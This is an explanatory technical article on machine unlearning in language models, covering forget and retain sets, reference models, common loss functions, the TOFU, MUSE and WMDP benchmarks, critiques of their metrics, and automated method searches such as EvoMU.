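# Automated Search for Unlearning Methods, and How to Tell Removed Knowledge from Hidden Knowledge

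## Unlearning, and the difference between hiding knowledge and removing it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. This is difficult because a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, stores what it has learned across billions of numerical weights. A given phone number or recipe isn't held in any single weight that could be found and deleted. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would remove the knowledge, but for a large model that costs far too much to do on request. Most unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights with a short extra round of training. Someone then has to judge whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, which is harder when a program, rather than a person, chooses the methods.

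### Forget set, retain set, reference model

The forget set is the data whose knowledge the model should lose. The retain set is the data on which it should perform as before. The reference model is trained without the forget set, either from the start or from a point before fine-tuning, and shows what real forgetting looks like.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, write the standard down formally. Let $\Theta'$ be the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ a model trained on the retain set alone. Training involves chance (the initial weights, the order of the examples), so each symbol stands for a distribution $\mathcal{L}$ over possible models. Unlearning succeeds when

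$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen distance and some tolerance $\tau$. One can measure the distance between weights or between behaviours, but the comparison is always with the reference model.

A model that has properly forgotten something may therefore still answer questions about it. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports how well models answer questions about the news articles in a benchmark's forget set, scored out of 100. The original model scored 62.9, and the reference model, which had never seen those articles, scored 33.3. A model unlearned with the crudest standard method scored 0, which is further from the reference model's score than the original model's was.

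Much also depends on how broadly the forget set is drawn. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "untraining", which cancels the effect of specific examples, from "unlearning", which cancels the whole concept those examples illustrate. The reference model for unlearning must therefore never have trained on any instance of the concept. If a training corpus explains the same laboratory procedure in fifty places and the forget set lists three of them, perfect untraining may change almost nothing. Yoon and colleagues, however, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified set of data, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both.

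### What people want it for

Privacy was the first motivation for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and machine-learning researchers commonly take it to cover trained models as well as datasets. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls that reading open to debate. Where it holds, hiding a model's output can fail to address the complaint. If a company used someone's records without consent, it has to remove the influence of those records on the model. It may not matter if the model can still infer things about that person from data that other people agreed to share.

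Yoon and colleagues extend the point to skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning copied from a competitor's model without permission, and must later make the model unlearn it. If the model refuses the copied problems but keeps the mathematical skill it gained from them, it has not fully unlearned the data.

Copyright is a different sort of problem, because the dispute is usually about what comes out. American courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to the original, and here removal can fail where suppression would help. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, having learned from people's own holiday photographs. Stopping the output is therefore the relevant aim, imperfect as any filter must be when no program can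 compute substantial similarity. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to the middle of 2026, likewise rate suppression as an adequate defence against verbatim copying. (Bogen and colleagues leave aside whether the weights themselves could count as an infringing copy. If a court held that they did, suppression would not be enough.)

Researchers disagree about whether hazardous knowledge must be removed or whether suppressing it is enough. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons as a target for unlearning. The aim is a model that cannot help a malicious user. *SoK* (2025), a systematization of the field, distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant to suppress its effects on behaviour, and treats hazardous knowledge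 as a case where suppression can be enough. But Shankar and colleagues hold that only "true forgetting", which they define as equivalence to the reference model, is a meaningful defence.

Much of this disagreement depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every query and can add filters around the model, so suppression that survives determined questioning may be enough. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can undo the suppression by training the model further. For open-weight models, Shankar and colleagues have the stronger argument. They also report that no method they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting. Yoon and colleagues take a similar view, accepting that non-disclosure is often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs, but asking for more when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model.

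### Suppression and removal

In TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, a model learns the biographies of 200 authors, all invented so that it can't have read about them elsewhere. Suppose one of them was born in Porto, and a developer applies an unlearning method to twenty of the authors, including her. If the model then names another city or produces nonsense when asked where she was born, it has forgotten her birthplace by the ordinary test.

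The developer then trains the model briefly on facts unrelated to Porto about some of the other nineteen authors, such as one man's birthplace and another's first novel. If the model now outputs "Porto" again, the answer is very unlikely to have come from the new training, so it was still in the weights, and the method had only stopped the model from giving it when asked. This is suppression, in which the knowledge no longer appears under ordinary questioning but remains in the weights in recoverable form. Removal means that nobody can recover the knowledge from the weights more easily than from a model that never had it.

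The comparison with the reference model is necessary because a model that never read the author's biography might also say "Porto" now and then if she has a Portuguese name, and might do so more often once the extra training has made it more likely to name birthplaces. The developer has to give the reference model the same extra training and see whether the unlearned model does better.

### The basic methods

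Five loss functions recur throughout the literature. A loss function is the quantity that training pushes down, and each of these is short enough to fit on a line. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ for averages over the forget and retain sets. The starting model, before any unlearning, is $\pi_0$. (Papers on these methods often call $\pi_0$ the "reference model", which invites confusion with the retrained one.)

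Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, by minimizing the log-likelihood of the answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

This quantity has no lower bound. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show on a toy classifier that the weight updates stay the same size even when the probability of the answer is almost zero. The weights keep changing until the model produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

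Gradient difference subtracts the log-likelihood of the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$, so that minimizing the whole also keeps the other answers likely:

$$\mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response and compares its probability with what the starting model gave it:

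$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Without the "1 +", minimising this loss would be gradient ascent again, apart from a constant. The "1 +" keeps the loss from falling below zero and makes the gradient shrink as each answer becomes unlikely. Zhang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than it does under gradient ascent.

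SimNPO, which Fan and colleagues proposed, drops the starting model and divides by the length $|y|$ of the answer instead. In its usual setting the loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

They criticized NPO for focusing training on answers the model had barely learned and too little on those it had memorized well. Both methods usually add the retain term from gradient difference.

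Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, ignores the answers and works on activations, the intermediate values inside the network. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, $u$ for a fixed random direction and $c$ and $\alpha$ for constants, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

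On forget-set text the activations turn into noise, while on retain-set text they stay close to those of the starting model, $h_0$.

Fan and colleagues compared four of the five methods on TOFU, where the models had to forget 5% of the authors. The forget score is a p-value from a comparison with the reference model, so a value near 1 means the test does not distinguish the two models. Gradient ascent and gradient difference both scored below 10⁻⁸, while NPO scored 0.79 and SimNPO 0.99. General ability started at 0.62 and fell to 0 under gradient ascent, but only to 0.57 under NPO and 0.58 under SimNPO. However, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift from the starting model and lose a good deal of ability, because SimNPO's forget loss has no term to keep them close to it.

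None of the five formulas includes the reference model. Four lower the probability of particular strings and the fifth scrambles activations, so any removal of knowledge would be a side effect. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that gradient ascent and NPO can simply shift probability from the forbidden sentence to paraphrases of it. Yoon and colleagues accordingly classify gradient ascent and NPO as "likelihood suppression" and RMU as "obfuscation". *SoK* reviews evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge behave like suppression in practice.

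### Why the problem invites automation

NPO changes the gradient ascent formula by adding a "1 +" inside a logarithm and a ratio to the starting model. SimNPO replaces that ratio with a division by length. Human researchers made both changes in 2024, and a program could propose hundreds of similar edits.

Hill-climbing is the simplest way to use such a program. It changes a candidate (one unlearning method, loss function or setting), measures the result, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. A search loop is the automated cycle of proposing, training, scoring and selecting candidates. Unlearning suits a search loop better than many research problems do, at least on the standard benchmarks, because trials don't take weeks and judging the results doesn't require an expert. A TOFU run in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues is ten passes over a forget set drawn from a few of the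 200 authors. A program then computes one score for forgetting and another for what the model has kept, without a human grader. The search can also tune the constants $\beta$, $\lambda$, $c$ and $\alpha$.

The objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. Yoon and colleagues describe this already happening slowly among human researchers. When the accepted score is failure to produce the right answer, methods built to block answers have an advantage, and "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression. A search loop applies the same pressure much faster, and nobody has to examine the model between candidates.

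The idea of automating this work dates back to at least 2024. That year, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger described a numerical test for removal, based on retraining, in a post on removing information from model weights. A reader suggested that the test would be a great target for automated research and asked how worried one should be about Goodharting. The reader later added that researchers had in a sense already tried this by combining unlearning with meta-learning (here, training a model in advance to resist later retraining), though not necessarily for the same reason.

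## What the standard forget and retain scores measure

Automated searches for unlearning methods mostly optimize scores from three public benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. The formulas in these benchmarks are a search program's only measure of forgetting, so small choices in a formula, such as whether it compares the unlearned model with the reference model, affect what kind of method the search finds.

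### TOFU

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, which makes 40, 200 or 400 questions. Three other question sets measure what the model has kept about the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world.

The simplest score is answer probability. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes long answers look improbable. TOFU corrects for this by taking a root, $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$ to question $q$. For questions about real authors and world facts, it instead uses the right answer's share of the total probability across several options.

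ROUGE-L compares the model's written answer with the correct one by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, gaps allowed. TOFU divides the length of that sequence by the length of the correct answer. One correct answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which has ten words. A model that writes the same sentence but ends it with "Romance" gets the fact wrong but matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, while a model that correctly answers just "Historical fiction" scores 0.2. *Unlearning That Lasts* compared ROUGE-L with human judgments of correctness on 360 queries and found poor agreement, whereas a language model acting as judge agreed with the humans almost perfectly.

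The truth ratio is meant to catch knowledge that survives in other words. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of each correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ built on the same template. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i|q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A model that knows the fact finds the paraphrase much likelier than the wrong answers, so its ratio is well below 1.

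TOFU's main forget score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the reference model. Each model's ratios give a curve showing the fraction of forget questions whose ratio falls below each value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A p-value near 1 counts as good forgetting. Maini and colleagues chose the ratio over plain probability because two reference models that differ only in their random seed can assign quite different probabilities to the same answer.

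The p-value also depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 with 40 questions and about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with 400. The same imperfect method can therefore pass on the smallest forget set and fail badly on the largest.

TOFU's retain score, called model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE-L and $\max(0, 1-R)$ on each of the three other question sets. A harmonic mean (the count divided by the sum of the reciprocals) falls sharply if even one number is close to zero.

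### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the forget set has five questions. On the first, the reference model gives the five wrong answers length-corrected probabilities of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, which average 0.14, and gives the paraphrase 0.20. The truth ratio is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70. Repeating this for every question and model might give the following truth ratios.

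| Model | Truth ratios | Largest gap | Forget quality | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 1.05, 1.20 | – | – | 0.36 |
| Original | 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.98 |
| Candidate A | 0.65, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Candidate B | 1.30, 1.45, 1.60, 1.80, 2.10 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.00 |

Every ratio of the original model lies below every ratio of the reference model, so the gap is as large as it can be. Candidate B has an equally large gap in the other direction, because it makes the right answers less likely than the wrong ones to a degree that the reference model never reaches. B ranks first on ROUGE-L, but its forget quality is no better than the original model's.

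For the retain score, suppose eight of candidate A's nine numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.72. The harmonic mean is 9 / (8/0.8 + 1/0.1) = 9/20 = 0.45.

### MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text instead of invented biographies in *MUSE*. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights on BBC news articles in one experiment and on the Harry Potter books and related fan pages in another. For each experiment, they also trained a reference model on the retain set alone.

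Verbatim memory measures how closely the model reproduces passages from the forget set. The model gets the opening of a passage, and ROUGE-L compares its continuation with the original. Knowledge memory uses ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers with reference answers, on questions that GPT-4 wrote from the same text. The retain score is the same measure applied to questions about the retain set.

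The third score, privacy leakage, depends on whether an outsider could work out that the forget set was once in the training data. For each article, an attack looks at the tokens the model found least likely, since even these tend to be fairly likely in text the model has trained on. Let AUC be the probability that a random forget-set article looks less familiar to the model, by this measure, than a random article it has never seen. A value of 0.5 means that the attack cannot distinguish the two kinds. The score is

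$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

The ideal score is zero, and Lee and colleagues accept anything from −5% to +5%. A large negative value means the forget set still looks familiar to the model, while a large positive value means it looks stranger than unseen text, which is also a problem because it reveals the unlearning. In the news experiment the reference model's AUC was 0.47, so the score could range from −100% to about +113%. The table gives some results from that experiment, with the other scores out of 100.

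| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge memory | Privacy leakage | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

NPO almost eliminated recitation of the articles, but the model could still answer questions about them, so the verbatim memory score alone would have been badly misleading. Of the eight methods in the news experiment, gradient ascent had the privacy leakage score closest to zero, but only its retain score shows that it wrecked the model. It presumably did well on leakage because a wrecked model assigns every article an equally low probability.

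### WMDP

WMDP is entirely multiple-choice. Li and colleagues give the model a question with four options and count whichever of the letters A to D it rates most likely as its answer. The target is 25% accuracy, the same as guessing. The retain score is accuracy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, which they mark in the same way.

After unlearning with CUT, a close relative of RMU, the model Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions also fell steeply, but the other subjects outweighed them in the average.

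The questions are a proxy that covers knowledge adjacent to weapons work, since publishing the dangerous details would defeat the purpose. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in, at least for multiple-choice accuracy.

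MMLU is a weaker proxy for what a model has kept. It only compares the scores the model gives to four answer letters, so a model that can no longer write a sentence may still do well. In the same experiments, a rival method, LLMU, left Zephyr-7B with 45.2% on MMLU but lowered its conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports a similar difference between the two kinds of measure on a set of historical facts. SimNPO lowered MMLU from 59.6% to 57.7%, but when an automated judge compared the unlearned model's replies with the original model's, the unlearned model's win rate was 0.10, where 0.5 would be parity.

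### Pushing a score down and matching the reference model

Researchers usually try to lower answer probability, ROUGE-L, verbatim memory, knowledge memory and WMDP accuracy. For forget quality and privacy leakage, the best value is instead the reference model's own, and a method can miss it in either direction. This is the most important difference between the scores for anyone who optimizes them automatically.

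The two kinds of score disagree because a model that never saw the data doesn't score zero. Maini and colleagues measured ROUGE-L on TOFU answers before training any model on the dataset. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, scored 0.44, even though the authors in the questions are fictional. Training on their biographies raised the scores to 0.98 and 0.87. Some of the early overlap comes from answers that repeat the question's wording. *Unlearning That Lasts* also notes that many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, which a model gets right half the time by guessing.

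A search that pushes ROUGE-L below the score of a model retrained without the forget data trains the model to avoid answers that the retrained model would sometimes give. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) therefore judges ROUGE-L on TOFU by how close it is to the retrained model's score, and takes much lower scores as a sign of mostly nonsensical output. MUSE is less consistent. It defines success as scoring about the same as the retrained model on any measure, but it treats lower scores as better for verbatim and knowledge memorization, and counts the zeros from gradient ascent as complete success on both.

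WMDP uses a fixed target of 25% accuracy instead of a reference model. A model that had never read anything hazardous might score above 25% by ruling out implausible options. Accuracy far below 25% would be suspicious, because a model can avoid the right answer that reliably only if it still has some way of identifying it.

In practice, people push scores down because nobody has a reference model outside a benchmark. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) encountered a problem with this when they ranked eight methods on TOFU in *OpenUnlearning*. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting (higher means less knowledge), privacy and utility. The reference model scored only 0.31 for forgetting and 0.58 overall, so a candidate could in principle outrank a model that was not trained on the data. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting but came last, with 0.009 overall,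 because its privacy score, which is measured against the reference model, was 0.003. SimNPO came first with 0.53 overall, and its forgetting score of 0.32 was almost the same as the reference model's.

Dorna and colleagues ran 27 tuning trials for each method and selected among them on forgetting and utility alone, since a developer in practice would have no reference model to compute privacy with. The tuning therefore didn't use the privacy score, which was the score that exposed gradient difference.

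### Testing the scores on models with known histories

OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues' software framework, also includes a test of the scores themselves. The test uses more than 450 published checkpoints (saved copies of models) to check how well each of twelve measures of what a model still knows agrees with what the researchers already know about the model's training.

The first property they tested is faithfulness. They trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's 20-author forget set, presented in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A measure's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a higher knowledge score to a randomly chosen model from the first group than to one from the second, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

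The second property is robustness, which they tested on roughly 400 unlearned models from eight methods. They first dropped models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and those that the measure itself did not rate as unlearned. Then they did two things to the rest. One was quantization, which stores the weights less precisely and teaches the model nothing. The other was relearning, here through further training on the forget set. With $m$ for the knowledge score and $\Delta$ for its rise during relearning, the two robustness scores are

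$$Q = \min\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\,1\right), \qquad R_{\text{relearn}} = \min\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{reference}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\,1\right)$$

A measure scores lower if it indicates that a model's knowledge has been removed, but the knowledge then returns faster than the reference model can learn it. The overall score combines faithfulness and robustness using harmonic means.

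| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% (used in MUSE's privacy leakage) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

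Extraction strength, which ranked first, depends on how much of the correct answer someone must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. Exact memorization is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. Both are more demanding tests than asking a question once and reading the reply.

Of the twelve measures, the truth ratio was the most faithful and among the worst on relearning. It separates models that trained on the facts from models that didn't, which is what TOFU uses it for. But it often gives a passing score to an unlearned model whose knowledge comes back quickly, a serious weakness if the aim is to distinguish removal from suppression. These results come from one benchmark and one model with a billion weights. The twelve measures also don't include forget quality or privacy leakage themselves, only the quantities used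 to calculate them.

### Distance from the reference model

Forget quality compares two models on a fixed list of answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, examined how much the score depends on that list. They used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-weight model forget two TOFU authors. Forget quality rose from about 10⁻²¹ to about 10⁻⁵, yet the model still gave word-for-word correct answers to questions from the forget set. When they recomputed the score with the original answers in place of the paraphrases, it dropped to about 10⁻³¹. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ still fails TOFU's standard, but a hill-climbing program would have recorded the rise from 10⁻²¹ as a large improvement.

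Their alternative, FADE, uses no fixed answers. Both models write their own answers to each question, 100 apiece, and each model then rates the other's. With $p_R$ for the reference model and $p_U$ for the unlearned one,

$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_R}\!\left[\log\frac{p_R(x|q)}{p_U(x|q)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_U}\!\left[\log\frac{p_U(x|q)}{p_R(x|q)}\right]$$

The value is zero if the two models behave identically. Even reference models differ a little from each other, so Cho and colleagues trained three with different random seeds and used the distance between them as the realistic target.

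None of the five methods tested on TOFU came close to the FADE target. NPO and a method that teaches the model to refuse often levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further away the longer they ran. Inverted hinge loss, a newer method, missed the target even though its forget quality and model utility were near-optimal on the 20-author set.

One example shows where the distance comes from. When asked for the profession of an invented author's father, the reference models make similar guesses: a videographer, a dermatologist in Taipei, a massage therapist. The unlearned models assign extremely low probability to all of these answers. After gradient ascent, the model repeats the word "narratives".

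Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators that were supposed to forget a painter's style. The usual score is the share of images that a separate classifier does not recognize as that style. EDiff scored 98% for Van Gogh, but unlearning raised the model's FADE distance to the reference model from 108 to 328. Two reference models were 1.9 apart. All four methods increased the distance for all three painters. EDiff and ESD, another high-scoring method, produced images with no style at all, whereas a model never trained on Van Gogh's paintings produces images in some other, consistent style when prompted for a Van Gogh.

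However, a large FADE value doesn't mean that the knowledge is still there. A model that repeats "narratives" behaves very differently from the reference model but may reveal nothing. A polite refusal also counts against a method, although many developers would want one. FADE shows that these methods fail to reproduce ignorance, but not whether they leave recoverable knowledge behind. It also can't be computed without a reference model.

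### Knowledge that survives in other words

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "spurious unlearning" for cases where the scores indicate success but the model's answer still contains the fact. They unlearned 20 TOFU authors from a 1-billion-weight model. After gradient ascent, the model was broken and answered a question about one author's parents by repeating "always" endlessly. Yet its answer probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio (inverted here, as $\max(0,1-R)$, so that lower means less knowledge) were all 0.00, the best possible score on each.

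After NPO, the model was asked which language an author writes in and correctly answered "She mainly writes in English", although its scores on the question had fallen from 0.98, 1.00 and 0.63 to 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34. The inverted truth ratio of 0.34 corresponds to $R = 0.66$, which means the model still found the right answer more likely than the average wrong one, so the drop in this score alone doesn't show that unlearning succeeded.

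A model with no knowledge of the author might also guess English, so this case is weak evidence on its own. Li, Wang and colleagues got stronger evidence from a follow-up experiment. They sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into a top fifth, a middle band and the rest. A language model then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the correct one, and the most probable answers were the closest. Answers from the NPO model scored only slightly below that top group and considerably higher than answers from a retrained model, which rules out lucky guessing as the general explanation.

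They attribute this to a "squeezing effect". The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. The increase goes mainly to answers that were already likely, which tend to be rewordings of the first. When they tracked the probabilities during training, both gradient ascent and NPO made these answers more likely at first. Gradient ascent later destroyed the model, which ended the effect, but under NPO the effect lasted.

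In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) consider text further from the original wording. They argue that someone who wants a novel unlearned for copyright reasons would also expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it, and they built a procedure that generates such related text for any forget set.

The procedure fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set to see what else the model learns from it. It then rewrites sentences from the forget set over several rounds, favouring wording that the fine-tuned copy finds likely and pushing each sentence's embedding (the list of numbers the model uses to represent it) away from those of the forget set. It keeps only fluent sentences that fine-tuning made more likely, and whose distance from their nearest neighbours in the forget set is at least 1.5 times the typical distance between forget-set sentences.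 About 100 such sentences make up the surrogate dataset.

Jia and colleagues applied NPO and RMU to three models and three forget sets (a fantasy novel, toxic comments, and WMDP's biology material), which gave 18 unlearned models. They computed seven measures on each model, once on the forget set and once on the surrogate set, and called a measure inconsistent if the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), and no measure was consistent across all 18 models. In 68 of those 77 cases, the surrogate set looked less thoroughly forgotten than the forget set.

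For the novel, 38 of 42 comparisons were inconsistent, against 22 of 42 for the biology material and 17 of 42 for the toxic comments. One measure, based on how well a sentence compresses, gave the opposite result for every model on the biology material. The procedure selects for sentences that are hard to catch, so the overall figure of 61.1% isn't an estimate of how often the scores are misleading in ordinary use. When Jia and colleagues relaxed the required distance, the differences shrank, in some cases almost to zero.

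The fault may also lie more in the choice of test data than in the formulas, since in most of the inconsistent cases the measure did detect the surviving knowledge when applied to the surrogate sentences. Jia and colleagues reply that a score for copyright or safety purposes ought to report the worst case across the forget set and everything derived from it. They had no retrained model to compare with, so some of what looks like surviving knowledge may be what a model would learn anyway from other fantasy novels or biology papers. And if the goal is only to cancel the effect of the listed examples, as it can be in a privacy case, knowledge that appears only on sentences outside the forget set doesn't count as a failure.

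## What automated searches on these scores have produced

People competed to find unlearning methods before anyone automated the search. In 2023, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest in which entrants had to make an image classifier forget some of its training pictures. The classifier guessed age groups from photographs of faces. Scores depended on accuracy and on how each unlearned classifier compared with ones retrained without those pictures. SemEval-2025 Task 4 was a similar contest for language models.

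### The first agents

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) turns the NeurIPS contest and six other research competitions into tests for AI agents. Each agent is a language model that edits, runs and revises code for up to 50 steps or five hours. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the contest's baseline method, and 100 means it matched the best human entry.

| Language model behind the agent | Unlearning score |
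|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given ideas from an AI system that reads the literature | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, given ideas from papers and human entrants | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.2 |
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 5.6 |
| o3-mini | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | −18.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −94.7 |

Each figure is the best of eight attempts. In absolute terms, the human winner improved on the baseline by 61.9% and the best agent by 7.3%. The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran gradient ascent on the forget set, then trained on the retain set to repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this failed because a method has to balance forgetting and retention at every step. A change of data may also have contributed, since the agents chose their methods by results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, while the final test used faces.

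These language models all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The scoring was demanding, though, because it used hidden test data and compared the results with a human winner's. The reported results of the 2026 searches were far better, but the conditions were easier.

### How EvoMU searches

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) automates small changes to a formula, like those that distinguish gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model with 4 billion weights, writes the formulas. Each search takes 10 to 20 hours on two graphics processors.

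A candidate is a short Python function with four inputs. Two are the average log-probabilities per token that the model being trained gives to a batch of forget-set answers and a batch of retain-set answers. The other two are the same averages under the starting model. The function returns the loss, and a comment line inside it specifies how many epochs (passes over the data) to train for. Candidates can use only these inputs, so the search can't produce a method like RMU, which works on activations.

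The search begins with ten candidates. The program discards duplicates and code that doesn't run, then trains a copy of the target model with each remaining loss. This training uses LoRA, a cheap technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices, which the program merges into the model afterwards. It then scores the result on the benchmark. The language model writes five variants of each of the five best losses, which makes 25 new candidates, and then ten variants of each of the best three among those, which makes 30 more. To write a variant, it receives the parent's code, training curve and full set of benchmark results. In total the search tests 65 losses and returns the best it has seen, according to the score

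$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Utility} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Forget}$$

The forgetting half of the score is an average of terms such as one minus ROUGE-L and one minus answer probability on the forget set, none of which depends on the reference model. In line with the score, the instructions for writing variants tell the language model to strengthen forgetting if ROUGE-L or answer probability is still high, and to protect the retain set if utility is low. They don't mention that ROUGE-L or answer probability could fall too far.

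### Results beside the reference model

The table gives results for a model with 7 billion weights on the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors. The last column is the score from the formula above, calculated from the published figures. ROUGE-L and answer probability are the forgetting terms, and TOFU's model utility is the other half of the formula.

| Model | 1 − ROUGE-L | 1 − probability | ROUGE-L on retain set | Model utility | Selection score |
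|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Reference | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| EvoMU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The three older methods removed about half of the model's ability to answer questions about the retain set, the authors it was supposed to remember, while EvoMU removed very little. The result is fairly stable, since five searches with different random seeds gave an average utility of 0.63, still above the older methods.

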